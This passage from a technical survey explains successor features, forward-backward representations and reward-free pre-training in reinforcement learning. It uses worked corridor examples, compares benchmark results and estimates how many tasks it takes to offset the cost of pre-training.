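$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\, \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. An agent that uses this rule for one step, then follows the stored policy that had the highest estimated value, does at least as well as the best stored policy. The same argument applies in the next state, so the agent can keep using the rule at each step without doing worse. If the estimated values are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

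### A corridor with three cells

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a three-cell corridor, where it can move left, move right or stay. Its moves never fail, and the discount factor is 0.9. One feature is 1 whenever a step ends in the left cell, and the other is 1 whenever a step ends in the right cell. The agent has two stored policies, one that goes left and stays there and one that goes right and stays there.

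If the agent always goes left, every step ends in the left cell, so the discounted sum of the first feature is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ and that of the second is 0. The successor features are therefore $(10, 0)$ for going left and $(0, 10)$ for going right. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the left and 3 for each that ends on the right, then $w = (1, 3)$. The values of going left and right are 10 and 30, so the agent goes right. If the agent isn't given the weights, it can learn them by visiting each end once.

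Generalized policy improvement can also find behavior that none of the stored policies contains. Suppose the task is to avoid both ends, with $w = (-1, -1)$. Both policies then have a value of −10. Staying in the middle for one step and then following either of them gives $-0.9 \times 10 = -9$, the highest score of any action. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never leaves the middle, and its value is 0.

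Now suppose the task pays 1 for each step that ends in the middle and nothing at the ends. Both features are 0 in the middle, so $\phi^\top w$ is 0 there for all weights and cannot express this reward. A regression on equal numbers of samples from the three cells gives $w = (0, 0)$, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. But the agent already has what it needs for this task, because subtracting 1 from every reward gives the task of avoiding both ends, and a constant shift doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a feature that is always 1 would let the regression find this solution directly. In a corridor of five cells, this extra feature would not be enough, because the three features would be the same in all three inner cells and no weights could single out one of them.

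Barreto and colleagues also bound how much the agent loses on a new task compared with the optimal policy. With exact estimates, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\|$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector and the $w_j$ are the tasks for which the agent has optimal policies. An agent that has solved similar tasks should therefore do well, but the bound is often too loose to confirm it. If the corridor agent learned its policies for $w = (1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$, the bound for $w = (1,3)$ is about 45. The agent in fact loses nothing, and the most that anyone could lose by staying out of the ends altogether is 30.

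Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the guarantee to rewards that the features can't express. The bound on the loss then also grows with the largest gap between the true reward and an expressible one. For the middle cell that gap is at least 1, so the bound is at least 20, although no policy can earn more than 10. Under the theorem, performance degrades gradually as rewards move away from those the features can express, but this doesn't guarantee good performance for a particular reward.

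In practice, they propose using the rewards of earlier tasks as features. Any new reward that is a weighted sum of old rewards is then easy to express, and each policy's successor features are its values on the old tasks. This suits an agent that has already learned many tasks, but an agent that has only explored without rewards needs another source of features.

### How VISR learns its features

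Hansen and colleagues take the features from a skill classifier. Their method, VISR ("variational intrinsic successor features"), starts from mutual-information skills, in which the agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s)$, the classifier's log-probability for the skill's label $z$. So a label tells the agent which reward to pursue, and this is also what the weights $w$ do in successor features. VISR uses a single vector for both purposes and requires that, up to a constant,

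$$\log q(w \mid s) = \phi(s)^\top w$$

It does this by giving $w$ and $\phi(s)$ a length of 1 and using a von Mises–Fisher distribution as the classifier. Training the classifier then produces the features.

During pre-training, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random vector $w$ of length 1 and keep it for 40 steps.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$, except for an occasional random action. With generalized policy improvement, the agent also considers the policies for ten similar vectors.
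3. Turn the features $\phi(s)$ of each visited state towards $w$, so that the classifier guesses better.
4. Move $\psi(s,a,w)$ towards $\phi(s) + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',w)$, where $a'$ is the action with the highest score in the next state.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the robot visits the far corner equally often with $w = (1, 0)$ and with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0.4)$, so the corner's features settle at that vector scaled to length 1, about $(0.89, 0.45)$. The robot then earns 0.89 in the corner with either vector but −0.89 with $w = (-1, 0)$, so it has a reason to go elsewhere when $w = (-1, 0)$.

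When the task phase begins, the agent collects some rewarded transitions and fits $r \approx \phi^\top w$ by linear regression. It feeds the fitted vector to the policy it has already learned, then uses generalized policy improvement over that policy and those for nearby vectors. No network needs further training. VISR uses five-dimensional vectors, so the regression estimates only five numbers from up to 100,000 rewarded steps. Hansen and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 dimensions and suspect that the best number of dimensions depends on how much data the regression has.

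A simpler way to choose a skill is to try random ones and keep the one with the highest score. Regression did better than this search on 41 of 57 Atari games using the same data. One likely reason is that the search compares only total scores, whereas regression can learn from every reward, including those in low-scoring episodes.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's reward may not be linear in features learned this way. They argue that the features describe what the agent can control, which sensible tasks probably depend on. In a 10-by-10 grid, random weights on the learned features produced a wide variety of reward patterns. But a reward function on that grid has 100 values, one for each cell, and five weights can match only a small fraction of the possible functions. If the fit is poor, the agent can still start from the resulting policy and continue with ordinary reinforcement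 learning.

### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) predict where the agent will go instead of choosing features for the reward. For a policy $\pi$, let $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times that an agent takes action $a'$ in state $s'$ if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, counting the starting pair as one visit. If the states and actions can be listed, this *successor measure* is a large table, and multiplying it by the list of rewards $r$ gives the policy's values, $Q^\pi = M^\pi r$.

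The method approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$$

The *forward* representation $F$ describes where an agent is heading, and the *backward* representation $B$ describes how to get to a place. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. The vector $z$, which also has $d$ numbers, selects a policy, defined as

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

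Once the reward is known, the agent computes $z_R = Br$, the sum of the backward vectors weighted by the reward at each place, and follows the policy for that vector. If the factorization is exact, this policy is optimal. The value of $\pi_{z_R}$ under the new reward is $F(s,a,z_R)^\top Br = F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$. By definition, the policy picks the action that maximizes this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own values. Policy improvement therefore can't make it better, which means it is optimal.

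In the corridor, $B$ could be a list of three indicators, one for each cell. Then $z_R$ is the list of rewards in the three cells, and $F$ contains the expected discounted visits to each cell under the best policy for those rewards. A reward for the middle cell is as easy to express as any other. This approach is hard in larger environments because $F$ has to contain the solutions to all possible tasks at once.

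For image inputs, $F$ and $B$ are neural networks. Each training update uses a random $z$, a stored transition from $(s,a)$ to $s_1$, and an unrelated stored pair $(s',a')$. Expected visits to $(s',a')$ from $(s,a)$ should equal $\gamma$ times the expected visits from the next pair, plus 1 if $(s,a)$ is the same pair as $(s',a')$. The update moves the networks closer to satisfying this equation. It uses no reward, and every transition is informative because it shows which state followed the action.

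How the agent then computes $z_R$ depends on how the reward is specified. For a known goal, $z_R$ is the goal's backward vector. If some places are forbidden, the agent subtracts a multiple of their backward vectors. For a reward function, $z_R$ is the average of reward times backward vector over the log. If the agent can only observe rewards, it has to run its exploration policy again to collect a sample with the same distribution of states as in training. Computing $z_R$ is the whole task phase, which requires no planning or further training. The reward-free method of Jin and colleagues needs no further exploration once it has the reward, but it has to compute a new policy for each task.

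Touati and Ollivier tested the method on mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game *Ms. Pacman*. With the best number of dimensions $d$, it reached goals about as well as methods trained specifically for that. It could also handle tasks that those methods could not after training, such as going to the nearer of two goals. With $d = 25$ in a maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, because a small number of dimensions blurs nearby places together. They also note that the method relies on a good exploration strategy to supply its data, and that it treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

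Forward-backward representations and successor features are closely related. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that $F$ acts as a set of successor features for features obtained from $B$ by a linear transformation. The two approaches differ mainly in training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that forward-backward representations need no separate objective for learning the basic features.

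### Why one representation can't cover every reward

Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact factorization exists if $d$ is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that $d$ must be at least the number of state-action pairs. That number is 204 for the robot in the two rooms and infinite for a robot with continuous positions. With fewer dimensions, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values, however good the networks are. This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's guarantee that the loss is proportional to the approximation error, because too few dimensions keep that error above zero.

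A designer who knows what rewards will depend on can use fewer dimensions. If they depend only on the robot's cell, $B$ needs to describe only cells, and 51 dimensions are enough. Touati and Ollivier recommend this, and in *Ms. Pacman* they used only the player's position for $B$. The guess about later tasks that guided exploration therefore also guides how the agent compresses what it has learned.

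Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with training. The policy depends on $F$, but $F$ is supposed to predict what the policy will do, so updating either one leaves the other out of date. The usual convergence proof does not apply, and it is not known whether these updates converge. In an environment with three states and three actions, the predictions were still noticeably wrong after 100,000 training steps.

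Their alternative, *one-step FB*, predicts only the consequences of the policy that collected the log. This policy never changes, so the prediction target stays fixed. In the same small environment, the errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps. For a new task, the agent picks the action that would have the highest value if it then returned to the logged policy. On ten sets of simulated control tasks, one-step FB performed 24% better on average than the original method, though slightly worse on two of the sets.

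One round of improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Even when one round is enough in theory, it can require very accurate predictions. In a log from an agent that acts at random in a 30-step combination lock, the correct first action leads to the reward with probability $1/2^{29}$, or about one in 500 million, and the wrong one never does. The correct action has the higher value, but a tiny error in the estimate would hide the difference.

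Other work has found weaknesses at almost every stage of these methods. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that offline training can extrapolate badly to actions outside the data, which is also a problem for relabelled logs. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that are not a sum of rewards, and gives an example where the best policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The standard method may not find that policy because it always picks the highest-scoring action.

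Bendib and colleagues look at the random vectors that agents use for practice during pre-training. In $d$ dimensions, most random vectors reward things that the agent's behavior can barely affect. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ measure how much the agent's possible policies differ in each direction of the feature space, the average variance in return between policies is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

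Suppose policies differ in only 5 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average variance across features is 1 if there are 5 features but 0.1 if there are 50, so with 50 the agent has a much weaker signal about which policies are better. Bendib and colleagues instead add up the features along pieces of logged trajectories and use the results as practice tasks, which improved performance on unseen tasks by 20% on average. They note that benchmark tasks usually reward plausible movements such as walking or jumping, which are likely to appear in the log. The gain may be smaller for a task that requires something the exploring agent never did.

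Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that performance drops sharply when agents see images instead of positions and speeds. On a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, they trace the drop to the successor features. The basic features still predicted which trajectories earned high rewards, but the estimates of long-run value were much less reliable. The image encoder often focused on parts of the picture unrelated to the movement. Training it separately to predict the effects of actions made the value estimates more accurate.

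### Combining behaviors for rewards outside the span

Chandrasekar and Machado accept that a fixed set of features will approximate some rewards poorly, and let the agent change its weights over time. Their features are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which are patterns over the states, ordered by smoothness from a constant to patterns that change from one cell to the next. A few smooth patterns can approximate a reward that varies gradually across a building, but not one confined to a single cell.

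In the corridor, the two smoothest patterns are a constant and one that falls from left to right, with values 1, 0 and −1. Their best approximation of a reward of 1 in the middle cell is a reward of 1/3 everywhere. All policies then look equally good, so the agent may well settle at one end and earn nothing. Chandrasekar and Machado show a similar failure in a building with four rooms. When they approximated a reward at one goal with five patterns, the best policy for the approximation never reached the goal.

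They also bound the gap between the optimal values for the true reward and for its approximation by $k$ patterns:

$$\frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}$$

Here $\|r\|_G$ measures how much the reward changes between neighboring states, and $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the eigenvalue of the smoothest pattern left out. With two patterns and an agent that explores the corridor at random, the bound is about 8.2 and the actual gap is 6.7. A smoother reward or more patterns would make the bound smaller.

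More patterns don't always help in practice, because the agent also has to learn a good policy for every combination of them. On simulated running and walking robots, performance stopped improving somewhere between 20 and 50 patterns. On a four-legged robot, performance was best with a single pattern, which mostly captured the height of the torso. Agents trained from scratch on a single task still did substantially better in the end. With 50 patterns, forward-backward representations did about as well as the Laplacian features.

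The Laplacian Keyboard remedies this by adding a second policy that chooses a new weight vector every few steps. In the corridor, the pattern that falls from left to right provides only two behaviors, going left and going right. An agent that alternates between them passes through the middle on every other step. Starting from one end, it earns $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3, out of a possible 10, although neither behavior alone earns more than one reward there. In the four-room building, three behaviors of six steps each were enough to get the agent to the goal.

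The second policy has to learn from rewards. Chandrasekar and Machado gave it 200,000 rewarded steps per task, whereas fitting a single weight vector used 10,000 labelled samples. With 50 patterns and one set of exploration data, the policy outperformed the single vector by an average of 72% on the walking robot and 26% on the four-legged one. On the running robot, its average performance was the same as the single vector's, but it did 20% worse on one of the four tasks, walking backwards. The policy could have matched the single vector by choosing it every time, but it did not reliably find that vector within its 200,000 steps, and Chandrasekar and Machado suggest starting the search there. Over the same number of steps, the policy collected between 1.3 and 3.5 times as much reward, depending on the robot, as a standard algorithm that learned each task from scratch.

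## What unrewarded pre-training has gained in experiments

The third premise, that a pre-trained agent needs far fewer rewarded steps, is the easiest of the four to test directly. Researchers pre-train one agent without rewards, then give it and an agent with no pre-training the same small number of rewarded steps and compare their scores. The result depends heavily on the agent with no pre-training, and methods for training from scratch have improved so quickly that some of the early gains from pre-training have disappeared.

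### Six months of free play, then two hours with the score

Hansen and colleagues introduced the setup that later experiments followed in 2019 with VISR, the method that learns skills and successor features together. Their agent played each of 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without seeing the score, then for 100,000 steps with it. An agent acts once every four frames, so the rewarded phase lasts 400,000 frames, which Liu and Abbeel put at just under two hours of play. By the same conversion, the unrewarded phase lasts more than six months.

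Scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0% and a practised human player is 100%. VISR's median score over the 57 games was 8.99% and its mean was 109.16%. It reached human level in 12 games and did no better than random play in 13. The mean is much higher than the median because VISR scored several times the human result in a few games and very little in most.

Both the learned features and the regression on rewards contributed. When the agent ignored the rewards and switched between its skills at random, its median score was 3.77% and its mean was 49.66%. With features from an untrained network, the median was 3.60% and the mean was 40.01%. When the agent tried random skills and kept the best one instead of fitting weights to the rewards, the median was 3.45% and the mean was 63.57%.

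Some of this skill may be the ability to stay alive. Hansen and colleagues also trained an agent that received the same small reward for every step, which trains it to prolong episodes. This agent reached human level in 8 games, with a mean of 41.19%. In many Atari games, a player who survives longer also collects more points, so a high score does not prove that the agent has prepared for tasks in general.

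The comparison with agents that had no unrewarded phase was already mixed in 2019. SimPLe learns a model of the game and practises inside it, and its published results covered 26 games with 100,000 rewarded steps. On those games, after six months of unrewarded play, VISR had a lower median than SimPLe (6.59% against 9.79%) but a mean three times as high. The choice of games favors SimPLe, since they are the ones in which it beat random play.

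Learners without pre-training then improved rapidly. DrQ shifts each image slightly at random, so that the network can't rely on the exact position of every pixel. CURL trains the network to recognize two altered copies of the same image as a pair, and SPR trains it to predict its own features several steps ahead. Liu and Abbeel added a free phase of 250 million steps to DrQ, using their nearest-neighbor reward, APT, and then continued training the resulting value estimates on the game score. All the agents below had 100,000 rewarded steps in each of the 26 games:

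| Agent | Unrewarded steps | Median score (%) | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISR | 250 million | 6.6 | 111.2 |
| SimPLe | None | 9.8 | 36.2 |
| CURL | None | 17.5 | 38.1 |
| DrQ | None | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| SPR | None | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| APT | 250 million | 47.5 | 69.6 |

Comparing APT with DrQ is the fairest test of pre-training, because the underlying learner is nearly the same. Pre-training raised the median score by about 21 points. But SPR, without pre-training, came within 6 points of APT's median and had a slightly higher mean. Better use of the rewarded steps therefore helped about as much as 250 million unrewarded ones. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced later in 2021, plans with a learned model. Its median score was above 100%, again with two hours of play and no pre-training. Pre-training might help a learner of that kind too, but we can't tell how much from the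 results for VISR and APT.

Across all 57 games, APT had a median of 33.41% and a mean of 47.73%. It did better than VISR in games where points are hard to find, and worse in games that award them constantly. Liu and Abbeel attribute APT's advantage to its wider exploration and VISR's to its successor features, which let an agent adjust quickly when rewards are plentiful. They suggest combining the two.

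### Keeping the behavior instead of the weights

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, argued that these unrewarded phases were too short. They pre-trained agents for 16 billion frames, 16 times as many as VISR had. Their intrinsic reward, Never Give Up (NGU), combines two kinds of novelty. The first compares the current observation with everything the agent has seen in the episode. The second, the RND reward, covers all of training. The agent clears its memory for the first at the start of each episode, so the reward never fades.

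Without any game score, the NGU agent reached a median of 81.7% over 57 games and human level in 27 of them. DQN, the standard Atari learner of 2015, had a median of 80.8% and reached human level in 20 games after extensive training on the score. Campos and colleagues attribute the NGU agent's result to a strong correlation between exploring and the goals that game designers set, which makes it less remarkable than it would be on arbitrary tasks. In five games, the NGU agent did no better than random play.

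They were more interested in how an agent should use such a policy once it sees rewards. The usual approach, *fine-tuning*, copies the weights of the pre-trained network and continues training. The agent then learns quickly, but the new rewards soon overwrite its exploring behavior. Their alternative, *Behavior Transfer*, freezes the old policy and trains a new one beside it. The agent uses the old policy in two ways:

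1. At random moments, the old policy takes over for a number of steps. Most of these stretches are short, but a few are very long.
2. The new policy has one extra action, which means "do whatever the old policy would do here".

In the games where use of the extra action was tracked, the agent took it most often early in training and less often as its own policy improved. Most of the gain disappeared when the agent used only one of the two mechanisms. On a subset of 12 games, the median was 368% with both, 224% with only one, and 196% with neither.

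The main experiment allowed up to 5 billion rewarded frames, far more than the two hours of the earlier tests. The table gives median scores at the end, for all 57 games and for six in which rewards are especially hard to find:

| What the agent kept from pre-training | All games (%) | Hard games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 490 | 32 |
| Nothing, but it sometimes repeated a random action many times | 418 | 104 |
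| All weights | 508 | 105 |
| All weights except the last layers | 669 | 109 |
| Behavior | 539 | 193 |
| Behavior, and all weights except the last layers | 626 | 200 |

Copying weights helped most in ordinary games, where the agent finds rewards easily and mainly has to learn to see. In the hard games, copying behavior helped more. But an agent with no pre-training also reached 104% in those games by repeating each random action for longer, which carries it further from where it started. As with the combination lock, the apparent value of unrewarded pre-training depends on how well the agent it is compared with explores.

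Longer pre-training without rewards improved the final result in *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the hard games, but made no difference in *Pong*, where random moves find enough rewards.

Campos and colleagues also changed the rules of two games to separate exploring from scoring. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, only eating ghosts earned points, and the harder version deducted 10 points for each dot eaten. In *Hero*, only rescuing miners earned points, and the agent could lose 300 points for each wall it blew up. The NGU policy often had a very low or negative score. An agent that could use it still learned better than agents that could not, apparently because it reached distant parts of the game and could then learn what to do there. This is better evidence for the third premise than the high scores under the normal rules, though it comes from only two games.

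### Simulated robots and the failure to improve with more steps

In robot control, Liu and Abbeel gave an agent 5 million steps without reward and then let it learn tasks from images. On every task they tried, it learned faster than DrQ trained from scratch. The advantage was largest on tasks with rare rewards, several of which they designed themselves. Pre-training with a reward for rarely visited images gave no advantage over DrQ from scratch, and neither did starting with a network trained on ordinary photographs.

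Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons more systematic in *URLB*. Their benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent gets 2 million steps without a reward, then 100,000 with one. Its score is a percentage of what an agent achieves after 2 million rewarded steps on the same task. They tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same underlying learner, so that differences in the rest of the code would not affect the result.

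The best methods scored 40% to 70%. When given positions and speeds, an agent with no pre-training was competitive with most of the pre-trained ones. Pre-training was more useful with camera images, where an agent also has to learn what it is looking at, but most methods scored 20% to 50% lower with images than with positions. Methods that learn distinct skills generally did worse than methods that seek novelty or spread out their visits.

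Longer pre-training did not reliably improve the agents. Laskin and colleagues saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of unrewarded pre-training, then trained each copy on the tasks. In 9 of 18 comparisons, more pre-training either made no difference or made the agent worse. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested. Even if steps take few resources to run, they are of little use when adding more doesn't help.

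Two years later, in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues traced much of the problem to what the URLB agents kept from pre-training: a policy, value estimates and an image encoder, all trained to maximize an intrinsic reward. Estimates of future novelty are a poor guide to future task reward. Rajeswar and colleagues instead pre-trained Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of what each action leads to and practises inside it, and this model stays valid when the reward changes.

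In the task phase, their agent keeps the model and discards the value estimates. It keeps the exploring policy only if rewards are frequent. A planner then improves each choice by simulating several hundred short sequences of actions, concentrating on those with the highest predicted reward and repeating the search around them. With 100,000 rewarded frames and camera images, the average scores over the 12 tasks were:

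| Agent | Free phase | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | None | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | None | 28.2 |
| DrQ-v2, seeking disagreement between models | 2 million frames | 39.0 |
| Dreamer, seeking disagreement between models | 2 million frames | 76.6 |
| Full method of Rajeswar and colleagues | 2 million frames | 93.6 |

Unrewarded pre-training added 21 points to DrQ-v2's score and 48 to Dreamer's, though both used almost the same exploration method. How an agent stores its experience can therefore matter more than how it explores. Longer pre-training also began to help, with scores rising until about 4 million frames and mostly holding steady from there to 5 million.

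The exploring policy hindered the arm, which is rewarded only near a target. It swung the arm far from its starting position, but the targets tended to be closer, so an agent with a fresh policy found them sooner. The disadvantage grew when Rajeswar and colleagues made the rewarded region smaller. Their remedy requires knowing, before the task phase begins, whether rewards will be frequent.

They point out that URLB is a favorable test because the environment barely changes between the phases, so they also changed it in the task phase by adding delays and noise and altering the robots' leg lengths. With small and medium changes, the pre-trained four-legged robot did better after 100,000 rewarded frames than Dreamer did after a million without pre-training. The advantage over simpler pre-training with random moves was clear for small and medium changes, but not for the largest ones.

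### Learning a task from the log alone

An agent can also skip the rewarded interaction and learn from relabelled data. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this on logs of up to 5 million unrewarded transitions, in a procedure called Explore2Offline. For comparison, the same offline learner trains on a log of equal size from an agent that saw the reward and pursued the task. These are some of the scores, measured as total reward over an episode of 1,000 steps:

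| Task | Best exploration method | Random moves | Agent that pursued the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| The same, with a harder start or rarer rewards | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Turn an object with a finger | 977 | 544 | 978 |
| Reach a small target | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Stand on two legs | 627 | 298 | 993 |
| Walk on two legs | 456 | 147 | 980 |

Exploring without a reward worked nearly as well as pursuing the task, except for the walker. This is likely because a walker can fall over in far more ways than it can walk, and an agent seeking only novelty has no reason to prefer walking.

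The first column somewhat overstates the benefit of exploration, because it shows the best method for each task, and nobody could have known beforehand which one that would be. For example, the method with the best average on large logs scored 411 on a harder reaching task where another method scored 962. Averaged over all tasks, random moves did almost as well as the curiosity-based methods, much as they did in Pratticò and colleagues' maze. Random moves fail badly when they seldom reach the reward, as in the second row, but in many standard tasks they reach it more often.

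One log can be used for several tasks. The log from an agent that pursued a reward was the best one for that agent's own task, but when the goal changed, even slightly, it was sometimes worse than a log from an agent that had explored without any goal. The results varied a lot between tasks.

### A real robot, and rewards in its simulator

More recently, researchers have tried to eliminate the rewarded phase on the robot. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained forward-backward representations in simulation and used them on a real four-legged robot without further training. Such a representation works only for behavior that the training data cover. Earlier work on a humanoid robot had relied on recordings of human movement for useful data. Large collections of movement recordings don't exist for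 four-legged robots, so this robot had to find its own movements.

When the robot practiced random task vectors, its data became less varied over time and it rarely moved fast. FB-MEBE estimates how common each kind of movement is in the stored data and favors rare ones as its next goals. A stored state from a region ten times sparser gets roughly a hundred times the weight. On 17 simulated tasks that involved moving at a given speed, FB-MEBE had the highest average score of the unsupervised methods, mainly because it did better at high speeds. On tasks that involved tilting the body, it did about as well on average as a simpler version that picked stored states evenly, but it was better at steep tilts and worse at slight ones. With FB-MEBE, the real robot followed joystick commands, including walking forward with its body pitched by 15 degrees.

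But FB-MEBE does use rewards during pre-training, in the form of penalties for sudden changes of action, abrupt joint movements and sliding feet. Without them, the simulated robot dragged its feet so badly that its policies were unsuitable for the real one. Hu and colleagues also chose to have the agent vary its horizontal speed for the speed tasks and its body angle for the tilting tasks. FB-MEBE's success is therefore evidence for pre-training with some knowledge of the tasks, rather than for exploration without any.

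There is a good argument for going further in this direction. In a simulator, a reward function is a few lines of code that score each transition with very little computation. Hiding the reward is useful in a benchmark, because it tests what an agent can learn without it, but a company that wants a working robot gains nothing by hiding rewards it already has. If it knows some likely tasks, the agent can practise those and explore only to prepare for the rest. This resembles the theoretical case of listed rewards, where an agent that knew its 100 possible tasks needed far fewer episodes than one preparing for any reward.

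Rajeswar and colleagues tested a mild version of this idea by having the agent learn to predict the task reward during pre-training, without using the prediction to guide exploration. This made little difference for the walker and the four-legged robot, which find rewards easily, but it helped with the arm, which otherwise has to search for its target.

Rewards can also make exploration narrower. When Hu and colleagues added the penalties but kept the old way of exploring, the data became even less varied. They suspect this is because a robot that stands still incurs hardly any penalties. In Explore2Offline, a log collected for one task was sometimes poor training data for another. So it seems sensible to use rewards in simulation for what every later task will need, such as a steady gait, and a separate incentive to keep the agent exploring. FB-MEBE takes roughly this approach.

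### How many tasks pay for the free phase

None of these scores accounts for the resources used in pre-training. If an unrewarded step uses as many resources as a rewarded one, the number of tasks needed to offset pre-training is the number of pre-training steps divided by the number of rewarded steps saved per task. To calculate that saving, we need to compare against an agent without pre-training that reaches about the same score.

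The obvious baseline for VISR is DQN after 10 million rewarded steps, the number assumed in the earlier Atari example. DQN's median score over the 57 games was 8.61%, close to VISR's. VISR therefore saved 9.9 million rewarded steps per task. It would take 26 tasks in the same game for these savings to offset the steps used in the unrewarded phase, but each game has only one task.

This assumes that the 10 million are steps, not frames, which Hansen and colleagues don't specify. Campos and colleagues reprint the figure in a table whose caption describes the units as interactions of four frames each, which supports reading it as steps. But Atari researchers often count frames, and Hansen and colleagues do so in a chart of DQN's progress. If the figure means frames, DQN took only 2.5 million steps, pre-training saves 2.4 million steps per task, and it takes 105 tasks to save as many steps as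 the free phase used.

The estimated saving also depends on which score is used. VISR's mean was about four times DQN's, so by that measure DQN would have needed more training to match VISR, and VISR saved more. On the 26 easier games, however, DQN's median was 27.8%, four times VISR's. SPR also did much better than VISR's median on those games, with the same 100,000 rewarded steps and no unrewarded pre-training. Compared with SPR on those games, VISR saved nothing, so no number of tasks would make up for its pre-training.

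Two later experiments give better results:

| Comparison | Unrewarded phase | Rewarded steps saved per task | Tasks needed | Tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISR and DQN, 57 games | 250 million steps | 9.9 million steps | 26 | 1 per game |
| Behavior Transfer and long random actions, six hard games | 16 billion frames | About 4 billion frames | About 4 | 1 per game |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent and Dreamer | 2 million frames | Up to 1.9 million frames | 2 or more | 4 per robot |

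The second row compares Behavior Transfer, which reached a median of 101% in the hard games after 1 billion rewarded frames, with the agent that repeated random actions, which reached 104% after 5 billion. The same calculation doesn't work for an agent with ordinary random exploration, because its median rose only from 31% to 32% between 1 billion and 5 billion frames and may never reach 100%. If a task can't be learned without pre-training, that task alone could justify a very long period of unrewarded pre-training.

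The third row is the only one whose test includes enough tasks to make up for the frames used in the free phase. The saving of 1.9 million frames is an upper limit, because the pre-trained agent averaged 94% of Dreamer's final score and Dreamer may have reached that level before the end. But four tasks share each free phase, so pre-training reduces the total number of frames if it saves an average of more than 500,000 per task. That happens if Dreamer needs more than 600,000 frames per task to catch up with the pre-trained agent. In the tests with small and medium changes to the four-legged robot, Dreamer had not caught up after a million.

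These break-even points are far below the roughly $S$ tasks in the theory of listed states, because the agents needed good scores on only a few related tasks, not a guarantee for every possible reward. Even with a single task, pre-training can still break even when an unrewarded step costs more than the 4% of a rewarded step in the Atari example. The limit is about 25% for Behavior Transfer in the hard games and could be as high as 95% for the simulated robots.

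## When exploration is cheap and when it is costly or harmful

Hiding the reward rarely makes a step much cheaper, so large savings usually come from running the first phase in a different environment, for example by exploring in a simulator before working in the real building. The first premise is then about the difference in cost between two environments, and exploring the cheaper one helps only to the extent that it resembles the other.

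The table shows roughly how much environments differ. The speeds are round numbers for illustration, except for Atari, where agents make 15 decisions per second at normal speed.

| Where the agent explores | Time for a million steps | What can go wrong | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, a million steps per second | 1 second | The simulator is inaccurate | Nobody, until the policy leaves it |
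| Atari game at normal speed | 19 hours | The agent loses | Nobody |
| Robot, one step per second | 12 days | Wear, falls, broken objects | The owner and bystanders |
| Live website, one step every 10 seconds | 116 days | Unwanted orders and messages | The site's owner and users |
| 1,000 patients, one decision a day for each | 3 years | Harmful treatment | The patients |

Running more copies at once shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the cost or the damage per step.

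### Fast simulators and their errors

Environment steps take the least time and effort in a simulator. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. They could reset a fallen robot by overwriting a few numbers. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground, and the resulting policy also worked on a real robot.

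But those robots had a reward from the start. A fast simulator shortens ordinary training as well as unrewarded exploration, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both close to zero. If an engineer can write down the task and wait twenty minutes, pre-training can save at most twenty minutes per task. Pre-training is more useful when the robot is given its task only after leaving the simulator and the owner wants it done immediately, as with the joystick commands that Hu and colleagues gave their robot.

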